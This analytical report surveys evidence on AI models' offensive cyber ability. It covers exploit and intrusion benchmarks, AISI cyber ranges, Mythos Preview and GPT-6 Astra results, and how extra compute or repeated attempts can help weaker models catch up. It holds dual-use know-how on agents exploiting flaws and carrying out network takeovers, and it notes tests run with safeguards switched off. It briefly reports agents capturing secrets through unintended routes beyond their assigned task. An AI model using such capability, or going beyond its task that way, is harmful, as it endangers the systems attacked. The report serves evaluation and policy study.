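# Scaling, specialised models and agent systems in offensive cyber AI, and whether lagging countries can catch up

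## The dispute, and how offensive cyber capability is measured

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in software, turn them into working exploits and carry an intrusion through a network. For most of computing's history, only trained people had it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models for it since 2023. In April 2024, the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises. By April 2026, when AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, one model could attack a small simulated company network from start to finish. Researchers and companies disagree about where this ability comes from, and so about who will have it next.

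The scaling view is that a general model gets better at attacking software for much the same reasons that it gets better at programming or mathematics: its developer made it larger, used more computing power to train it and let it work longer on each problem. On this view, security training and clever surrounding software help only a little. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) offers some support. It tested nine models on the same set of browser flaws and found that changing the model affected the results far more than changing the software around it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because that software was fully replaced for only one model, and the replacement was an ordinary coding tool, not an organised team of agents. The nine models also differ in more than size. If the scaling view is right, a country short of the best chips will stay behind in hacking for as long as it stays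 behind in AI generally.

The rival view is that specialised training and good organisation can make up for a weaker model. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security firm 360, has put it most openly. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, quotes him as conceding that Chinese models still have a gap of 20–30% in "base capability", but arguing that China cannot wait for parity. His company layers its models on top of its own security knowledge, vulnerability data and automated pipelines. He describes the American route as raising a "genius hacker" and 360's as organising a "professional attack-and-defence team". Zhou has a product to sell, and Reuters could not verify his claims about it, but the position doesn't depend on the product. He disputes how much of the gap between the models organisation can close, not whether the gap exists.

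The question became urgent in 2026. In April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected partners. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at developing exploits was a primary reason for withholding it from the public. 360 presented its answer in late June, and The Decoder reports that Zhou warned of a "one-sided transparency" in which the United States could scan Chinese systems for flaws while China stayed blind. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said that same week that AI models that dramatically accelerate cyber threats were only months away.

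### Models, compute and scaffolds

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine which token it is likely to produce next. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Post-training follows this general training. The developer shows the model examples of good work, or lets it attempt tasks and reinforces whatever led to success. In this report, a specialised model is one whose developer has given it extra training on security tasks.

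Run-time compute, which much of the literature calls inference compute or test-time compute, is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Every token requires some calculation, so a model that tries ten approaches uses far more compute than one that stops after the first. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count everything the model reads, writes and reasons through towards its token budget, and allow up to 100 million tokens for a single run of the longest cyber test. They point out that many evaluations stop at one modest budget, so a failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

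A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes, feeds the output back, summarises the record when it grows too long, and determines when the run ends. A model and its scaffold together make an agent, and a multi-agent system has several model instances working on parts of one task. Small choices in the scaffold can matter. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), for instance, experiments with the rule for ending a run by comparing runs that end when the model stops on its own with runs in which the scaffold summarises the work so far and has the model continue.

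AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and a closed model as one that users reach only through an interface its developer controls. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can do any of this for copies of an open-weight model that have already been downloaded. Open-weight models also matter to the dispute because a group that could never afford to train a leading model from scratch can still take an open one, train it further on security work and build a scaffold around it.

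### Three kinds of work

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating vulnerability discovery with exploit development. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness, for example by reading source code for a place where the program could write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Exploit development means working out how to use a known weakness to make the program do something its owner never intended, up to running any code the attacker chooses. An attacker who starts without a known weakness needs both skills.

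A proof of concept, which is easy to mistake for an exploit, falls between the two. It is an input that triggers the flaw and typically crashes the program. Cheng and colleagues explain that it shows a bug is real and reachable, but not whether anyone could do harm with it. A given flaw may never let an attacker do more than crash the program.

Multi-step intrusion is another kind of work. An attacker who already has a foothold in a network tries to reach something valuable by exploring the network, collecting passwords and moving from machine to machine, while keeping track of it all. AISI describes real attacks as chains of dozens of steps across many machines and network segments, which take experts hours, days or weeks. This work requires persistence and a plan that survives setbacks, but much of it requires no new exploit.

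The distinction between discovery and exploit development matters because the evidence differs for each. Epoch AI finds a clear jump in exploit development with Mythos Preview, but the evidence on discovery is much less clear. Companies reported far more serious flaws after the model's release, but spending on the search also rose sharply, with Anthropic alone offering up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models may have been able to find many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but this is limited evidence because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unprompted in a large codebase. Discovery is also easy to divide among agents, since a thousand searches can run in parallel on a thousand files, so if 360's argument holds anywhere, it is most likely to hold for discovery. Building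 a difficult exploit is more like one long piece of reasoning, and it's less clear how a large group of weaker agents would help with that.

### Five tests

Most of the evidence on this dispute comes from five tests, each of which measures a different part of offensive cyber work.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the five, with 1,507 known flaws that Google's automated testing service OSS-Fuzz found in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a written description of one flaw, the source code from before the repair and a running copy of the program. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can read the error output and try again. It succeeds if the input crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. The task is therefore to reproduce a known flaw, which takes human experts about five hours from a public report. Variants range from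 a harder one with no description, which amounts to open-ended discovery, to an easier one that includes the repair, but developers usually quote scores for the standard task.

So a high CyberGym score shows neither that a model can find flaws unaided nor that it can exploit them. The flaws are also all errors in handling memory, mostly in C and C++ programs. The best agents scored around 20% in 2025, but Epoch AI now suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, meaning that the top models score about as high as problems with the test allow. It estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and the instructions do not make it very clear that crashing the program in some other way doesn't count. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor, has 920 flaws from 139 projects and also tests discovery and repair.

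ExploitBench goes deeper on far fewer cases. It has 41 flaws, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and other browsers, and all with V8's standard protections switched on. The agent gets the source code, working builds, a short description and the repair. Lee and Brumley then grade it on 16 milestones in five tiers:

- reaching the faulty code
- triggering the flaw
- gaining some control over memory inside the sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage
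- gaining control over memory outside it
- taking over the program's flow of execution and, at the very top, arbitrary code execution

Automatic checks use freshly randomised secrets to decide whether an agent has reached each milestone, so it can't pass by claiming success or copying a number from an old write-up. Cheng and colleagues note that arbitrary code execution here is comparable to taking over one browser tab, which is less than taking over the computer.

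ExploitBench does not test discovery, because the repair shows where the flaw is. For the same reason, nearly every model reaches the bottom tier on nearly every flaw, so reaching it means very little. Lee and Brumley also leave out the work an attacker would still have to do afterwards, such as turning the exploit into a usable payload, evading security software and making it work when the exact version of the target is uncertain. Each model makes three attempts per flaw and the headline figures count the best of the three, so they measure what a model can do at all more than how reliably it does it. The benchmark also covers only one engine, which is a narrow sample, although the engine is well chosen if the aim is to test models on a hard target.

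*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader but less finely graded. It contains 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but by default not the fix. It has to read a secret that it can reach only through unauthorised code execution. An AI judge then checks the record to see whether the agent used the assigned flaw. Depending on the model, between 36% and 83% of the captured secrets were obtained through that flaw. The rest don't count as successes in the main figure, although finding an unplanned way in is also a skill, and arguably a worrying one.

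ExploitGym's percentages are hard to interpret for several reasons. The main runs have the standard protections switched off; when the team switched them on and repeated the successful cases, most of the exploits failed. Nobody knows exactly how many of the flaws permit code execution. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's team privately estimates 60–70%, so a perfect agent would score well short of 100%. Partial progress earns no credit. Some failures are safety refusals, even though the team had arranged for the closed models' filters to be off. Wang and colleagues also gave each model one attempt per flaw, in the coding tool recommended for it, so the results measure model and scaffold together, and the main table doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

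AISI's narrow tasks are smaller and cover a wider range of skills. They are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a self-contained system and retrieve a hidden string, and they include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source), web attacks and cryptography. The suite has 96 tasks, and AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. Of those 70, 18 are at the level of a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 are for an apprentice (one to three years of experience), 19 for a practitioner (three to ten years) and 8 for an expert (more than ten years). A task counts as solved or not solved, and the usual score is the average over five attempts.

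AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, partly because success rates without the token limit are now too high to be informative. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI has timed experts on somewhat over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Each task is also self-contained, so a model could do well on all of them and still fail to find its way through a real network.

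AISI built "The Last Ones" to address that last problem. It is a cyber range, a simulated corporate network with planted weaknesses, with four subnets and about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. It usually gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and reports the average number of steps completed and how many runs completed all 32.

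The network has no defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalised for setting off alerts. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, adds that the range contains a deliberately built attack path, which a real company network does not have. Completing the range is evidence about attacks on small, poorly defended networks that someone has already got into. The steps must also be completed in order, so a model that gets stuck on one cannot show whether it could do the later ones. AISI cautions that when a model stalls, the record alone does not show whether it lacked the skill for that step or had lost track of what it was doing after such a long run.

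The tests also limit effort in different units, which matters in a dispute about compute. ExploitBench allows 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one action. ExploitGym allows two hours, and AISI counts tokens. Lee and Brumley defend counting turns because a dollar cap disadvantages expensive models and a time cap disadvantages slow providers. They note that the number of turns models completed in ExploitGym's two hours varied roughly eightfold. Their argument seems right, but equal turns do not mean equal compute. Between the models in their own study, output per turn varied about threefold, and the average cost of a run ranged from under a dollar to about $204. A gap between two models on any of these tests may therefore partly reflect a difference in how much compute they used. McFadyen and colleagues would prefer evaluators to publish performance as a curve over a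 range of budgets and compare models at the same budget.

### Milestones and full successes

The same run can get very different scores depending on whether the evaluator counts milestones or finished attacks. In an invented example, two models each attempt ten flaws on a test with 16 milestones per flaw. Model A reaches eight milestones on every flaw, for a total of 80 out of 160, or 50%. Model B reaches all 16 milestones on four flaws and only two on each of the other six, for a total of 76, or 47.5%. Model A scores slightly higher on milestones, even though it produces no working exploits and Model B produces four.

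An attacker has little use for half an exploit, so the count of full successes is the better guide to immediate danger. It is a poor guide to progress, because it stays at zero while a model learns to complete most of the steps and can then jump within a single release. The milestone score records that progress, but it also gives credit for easy early steps. The invented case is realistic. On ExploitBench, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% in tests by UK AISI / CAISI without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. A claim that one model has reached some percentage of another's ability can therefore be true on one measure and badly misleading on the other.

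## Capability from larger general models

The scaling view, or brute-force scaling, comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Exploit work draws mostly on general skills: reading and writing code, reasoning about what a program will do, and persisting with a long task after setbacks.
2. These skills improve as developers spend more compute on training.
3. So offensive cyber capability rises with training compute, even if nobody trains for it.

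The idea behind this is older than today's language models. "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, looked back on seventy years of AI research. Sutton argued that building human expertise into programs had repeatedly helped for a while, but that general methods able to use growing computing power had won in the end. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Applied to hacking, his lesson suggests that 360's vulnerability data and expert pipelines will help now but matter little later. However, Sutton was generalising from history and gave no timetable. He singled out two general methods, learning and search. Search uses computing power at run time, so a thousand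 agents trying a thousand approaches fit his lesson about as well as a larger model does.

The dispute with 360 also depends on a stronger claim than the conclusion above. Even if larger general models do become better at attacking software, a rival might get the same skill without as much training compute. A country short of chips will stay behind only if that compute is necessary, or if other methods are far harder. Most of the published evidence is only about whether larger models become better at attacking software.

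### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how well two Anthropic models write exploits. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a number of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In another 29 cases it gained control of the processor's registers, the small stores of data the processor works on directly, but got no further. The exploits targeted the JavaScript shell, which runs the engine as a standalone program, so they would not by themselves have taken over someone's browser.

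In a second, broader test, Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters a program, and Anthropic grades the worst crash on a five-tier scale, with the fifth tier being complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each reached the first tier in 150 to 175 cases, the second about 100 times and the third only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the first two tiers and a handful in the third and fourth, and it reached the fifth on ten fully patched programs.

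Mythos Preview found between two and four times as many basic crashes as its predecessors, depending on whether the first two tiers overlap. It also achieved ten complete takeovers, while its predecessors achieved none. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the main change was in exploit development.

Anthropic says that it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and argue that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. This is direct testimony for the first premise from the people best placed to know. But the word "explicitly" leaves open that the training text may have included a good deal of security material, and that reinforcement learning may have used programming tasks that happen to resemble exploit work. Anthropic's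 statement is evidence against Mythos Preview being a specialised security model, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size, because a model can improve generally without being larger.

Other evidence also supports the first premise. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the same internal tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model then in development, showed significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. AISI finds that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has grown at close to the rate that METR, a research non-profit, measures for software tasks in general. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a browser-exploit test than a second model, apparently the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, although the gap shrank when both had twice as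 many turns. Programming and security skills do seem to rise together, but this is only moderate evidence that one causes the other, because a developer that worked hard on both would see much the same pattern.

### Tests with other people's benchmarks

Readers may suspect that Anthropic chose its in-house tests to make its product look good. ExploitBench and ExploitGym reduce this concern because academic groups led the work on both. Anthropic still ran its own models on ExploitBench, but it gave the full records to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

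Cheng and colleagues report ExploitBench results for models run in the same scaffold, which had two variants. One variant prompted the model to keep going if it stopped early and to wrap up when it neared the turn limit. In this scaffold, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws across both variants, and no other model achieved it on any. One other model on the scoreboard achieved it on two flaws, but only in a proprietary scaffold. The models differed mainly in their ability to escape V8's sandbox. Several recent models could gain some control inside it, but only Mythos Preview could get out reliably.

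ExploitGym produced a similar gap. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks through the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Counting secrets the models captured by other routes raises the totals to 226 and 36. Both models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so this comparison holds the scaffold constant, although ExploitGym as a whole doesn't.

The flaws in both benchmarks are public, so the models' training data may have included them. Two findings suggest that memorisation doesn't explain the whole gap. For one V8 flaw, the known public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the approach it used with the author of a public exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. The second finding comes from SCONE-bench, an Anthropic test in which models try to steal money from smart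 contracts, which are programs that hold funds on a blockchain. An updated version used 12 thefts, all reported after the models' training data ended. Given eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a simulated total of $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

AISI's results are a more independent check, because it ran its own tests on its own ranges. AISI found in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

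In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, as often as the first Mythos checkpoint. On the six longest of AISI's narrow tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time within the 2.5 million token limit, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. With only ten runs per model, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. It is less likely to be luck that two companies reached, within weeks of each other, a level that no earlier model had approached.

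### Whether the jump was exaggerated

Epoch AI found in June that much of the disagreement over whether Anthropic had oversold Mythos Preview came from testers using different versions of the model. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference between the two models.

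Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and plotted models' scores by date. The April version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of the lead comes from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. The evidence for it is therefore narrower than an index of fifteen benchmarks suggests. However, at least ExploitBench and ExploitGym were new tests that no model had yet saturated, so it makes sense that a difference would appear there.

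The index mostly measures exploit development, so Epoch AI is confident of a jump there. For vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI had to rely on the flaws that companies reported. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of reported flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. But the case of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, suggests that higher spending on the search may explain much of the rise. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

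Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Consistent with this, Anthropic says its outside experts checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. This advantage is useful because checking reports takes skilled people's time. But it is much smaller than the advantage in exploit development, and a developer with weaker models could make up part of it by paying for more checking.

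### GPT-6 Astra and the frontier in late 2026

The tests that set Mythos Preview apart in the spring soon became too easy. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones. AISI responded with harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separately managed Windows environments for the office, administration and research, and automatic protection on individual machines. It has no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the agent starts on the network without a login and has to gain administrator control over the research systems without further guidance.

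In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, after an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth run short. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

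The range was easier than AISI intended because a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the external machines. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. So the result doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-run company. It is better evidence of the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly finish The Last Ones but failed every time on this network, which had no planned attack path.

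The security company Irregular also found a sharp rise in capability in tests it ran in cooperation with OpenAI, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a suite that uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

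FrontierCyber also tests discovery, which Epoch AI had no good way to measure in June. Some of its challenges require a model to find a new flaw, and Astra found and exploited several that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on the same challenges. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions seem poor. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top group, "Elite".

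General models have improved unevenly at offensive work, both between skills and between releases. In Irregular's tests of evasion (avoiding detection by security tools), Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was much better at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had achieved code execution on about half the flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra achieved code execution on this set much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*,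 a company blog post drawing on OpenAI's announcement, puts Astra's score on the newer flaws at 39%. Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100%, because the newer flaws may also be harder. Even so, the perfect score is a poor guide to how Astra would do on a flaw it had never seen.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Irregular is somewhat more cautious and reports that the abilities it saw didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

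### Why nobody outside can credit size

This evidence shows that newer general models are much better at offensive work than older ones. For the scaling argument to hold, the improvement must also have come from more training compute. Checking this requires knowing how much compute each model took, but no developer of a closed frontier model released in 2026 has published that figure. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the use of diverse, filtered datasets and of reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but does not give the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute used.

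Several explanations therefore fit the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview equally well. Anthropic may have built a much larger model, found better training data with more good code, or found better algorithms that get more ability out of the same compute. It may also have done far more reinforcement learning on long programming tasks, which would teach the persistence that exploit work needs. Several of these are probably true.

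For a country short of chips, it matters a great deal whether the gains came mostly from larger models, reinforcement learning, or better data and algorithms. A much larger model needs more chips to train and run, which is hard to avoid. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, though a developer can apply it to an existing model. Better data and algorithms depend more on skilled people, and ideas spread between laboratories more easily than chips do.

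Some evidence suggests that model size isn't the only source of capability gains. AISI's second Mythos checkpoint did better than its first, and two checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of parameters. AISI doesn't say what changed, but more training is a likelier cause than a larger model, and AISI notes that notable jumps don't always require a new release. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for a median of $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and nearly three times as long. If OpenAI had only enlarged the model, each token would probably cost more, and the total would fall only if the model used far fewer tokens. None of this is strong evidence, since prices reflect business decisions as well as compute.

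Epoch AI's trend line doesn't isolate the effect of scale either, because it plots capability against time. Training compute grew over that period, but data, training methods and algorithms also improved. A developer could isolate that effect much better by training models of several sizes on the same data with the same method and testing them all on ExploitBench. Only a few companies can afford that experiment with large enough models, and they have commercial reasons not to publish the result.

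There is much better evidence for the more modest claim that the choice of model makes a large difference when the scaffold, the software around the model, stays the same. On ExploitBench, every model had the same tools, instructions and number of turns, and one achieved code execution on 21 flaws while the rest achieved it on none. Carlini and colleagues likewise searched for new flaws with the same simple scaffold they had used for earlier models, so changes to the scaffold can't explain any improvement. In that scaffold, the model ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain interesting flaws, separate copies search the most likely files, and a final copy checks each report.

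However, when these tests kept the scaffold fixed, they usually used a simple one, and a weaker model may gain more from an elaborate scaffold than a stronger model does. Even the proprietary scaffold that raised one model from no flaws to two on ExploitBench was an ordinary coding tool. None of these tests compares a well-organised team of agents running on a weaker model with a stronger model in a simple scaffold, which is the contest Zhou says his side can win.

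## Spending more compute while the system works

The simplest way to get more out of a weaker model is to let it work longer or try more often. This requires no new training or better scaffold, so anyone who can pay for the tokens can do it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes serial from parallel spending. In serial spending, the agent makes one long attempt, with room to explore and fix its mistakes. In parallel spending, it makes several shorter attempts, and only one has to succeed. Parallel spending also requires a way to identify the successful attempt.

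An attacker can't always replace one long run with several shorter ones. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so splitting 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would have produced no completions. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of dividing one long run's budget among ten shorter runs on five benchmarks outside security. On two sets of questions that need no tools, the chance of at least one success rose by 19 and 28 percentage points. On programming and mathematics tasks, where the agent works in an environment that keeps its state, the gain was only 3 to 6 points, and it appeared only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Hacking looks more like the second group, although the comparison included no cyber tasks.

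### Longer runs

Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed results on security tasks, because many models soon stopped working coherently. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models released in November 2025 kept improving with larger token budgets, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

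The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Using more tokens is therefore an inefficient way to catch up. If each doubling added four points (an invented figure), going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 17 points, and gaining another 17 would mean going to a billion.

McFadyen and colleagues plotted five models' progress through The Last Ones against the tokens spent. They counted a curve as flat if, at the 100-million-token limit, it was gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had flattened at a low level, probably because it had reached steps it couldn't do. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had flattened near the top, where it had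 little left to gain. AISI had found that the earlier checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens.

Two Chinese open-weight models did worse when AISI tested them for its July report. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5. Because GLM-5.2 used its tokens as well as the closed models until it stalled, a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have got it further, though a scaffold better suited to the model might have. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks its results slightly understate their capabilities.

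Other studies vary the budget but keep the model the same. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) replayed finished runs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and counted only the successes that had cost at most $0.80. Removing that cap raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 56% to 74%, DeepSeek V4 Flash from 76% to 86%, and GPT-5.5 from 92% to 94%. V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, finished ahead of Opus 4.8 by making about 145 tool calls per challenge, compared with 24 for Opus, and it was still solving challenges after 800 calls. This is the best evidence that more run-time compute can increase capability. However, Cybench is public, so some of the models may have seen the solutions in training.

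More reasoning also greatly improves reverse engineering, at least in a strong model. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) had experts write 19 programs from scratch, so that no model could have seen them before, and compiled them into 262 versions, many heavily protected against analysis. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 5.8% of the versions at medium reasoning effort and 55.8% at the highest setting.

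Extra budget helped much less in finding business-logic flaws, where a program works as written but its rules let a user do something they shouldn't. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) raised its usual limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt on ten tasks. Of the 139 attempts that ran, eight succeeded, and five of those had stayed within the old limits. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. In one failed attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $13.18, tried 10,000 identifiers by brute force and ran out of time without proposing a flaw.

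AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, which may explain the difference. An agent can tell that it has triggered a memory flaw when the program crashes, and it can recognise a captured flag. A business-logic flaw produces no such signal, so an agent can search for a long time without learning whether it is getting closer.

Even on suitable tasks, a run can go on too long. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the token budget for each run grows, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. Beyond the budget where the cost per success is lowest, it is cheaper to start a new run than to continue the old one.

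### Repeated attempts

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

UK AISI / CAISI found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, while the most capable closed models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, it needs 22 runs to have at least a 90% chance of completing it once. A model with a 70% success rate needs only two, so Kimi K3 can reach a similar chance of success with eleven times as many runs.

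The figure of 22 is very uncertain, because one success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45% (a 95% confidence interval). At the top of that range, four runs would be enough, and at the bottom, about 900 would be needed.

Repeated attempts are useless when the chance of success per attempt is zero and nearly useless when it is tiny. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. If its average success rate were 7%, it would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't rule out that rate. At 7%, 32 attempts at each flaw would give a 90% chance of success, provided every flaw had the same odds. At 0.1%, the same chance would take about 2,300 attempts. But the test gives no evidence that the rate is above zero, and planning on 32 attempts would mean assuming the most favourable rate the data allow.

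### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is fairly reasonable for fresh runs on one fixed range, but not when p is an average over many different tasks. For example, a model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine has an average success rate of 10%. The formula gives a 90% success rate after 22 attempts at each task, but the model will still solve only 10% of the tasks, however many attempts it makes.

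Real results show a milder version of this. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 67.1% of its attempts. If its odds had been the same on every task, it would have passed about 99% of tasks at least once in four attempts. It passed 79.2%, so it failed all four attempts on roughly a fifth of the tasks.

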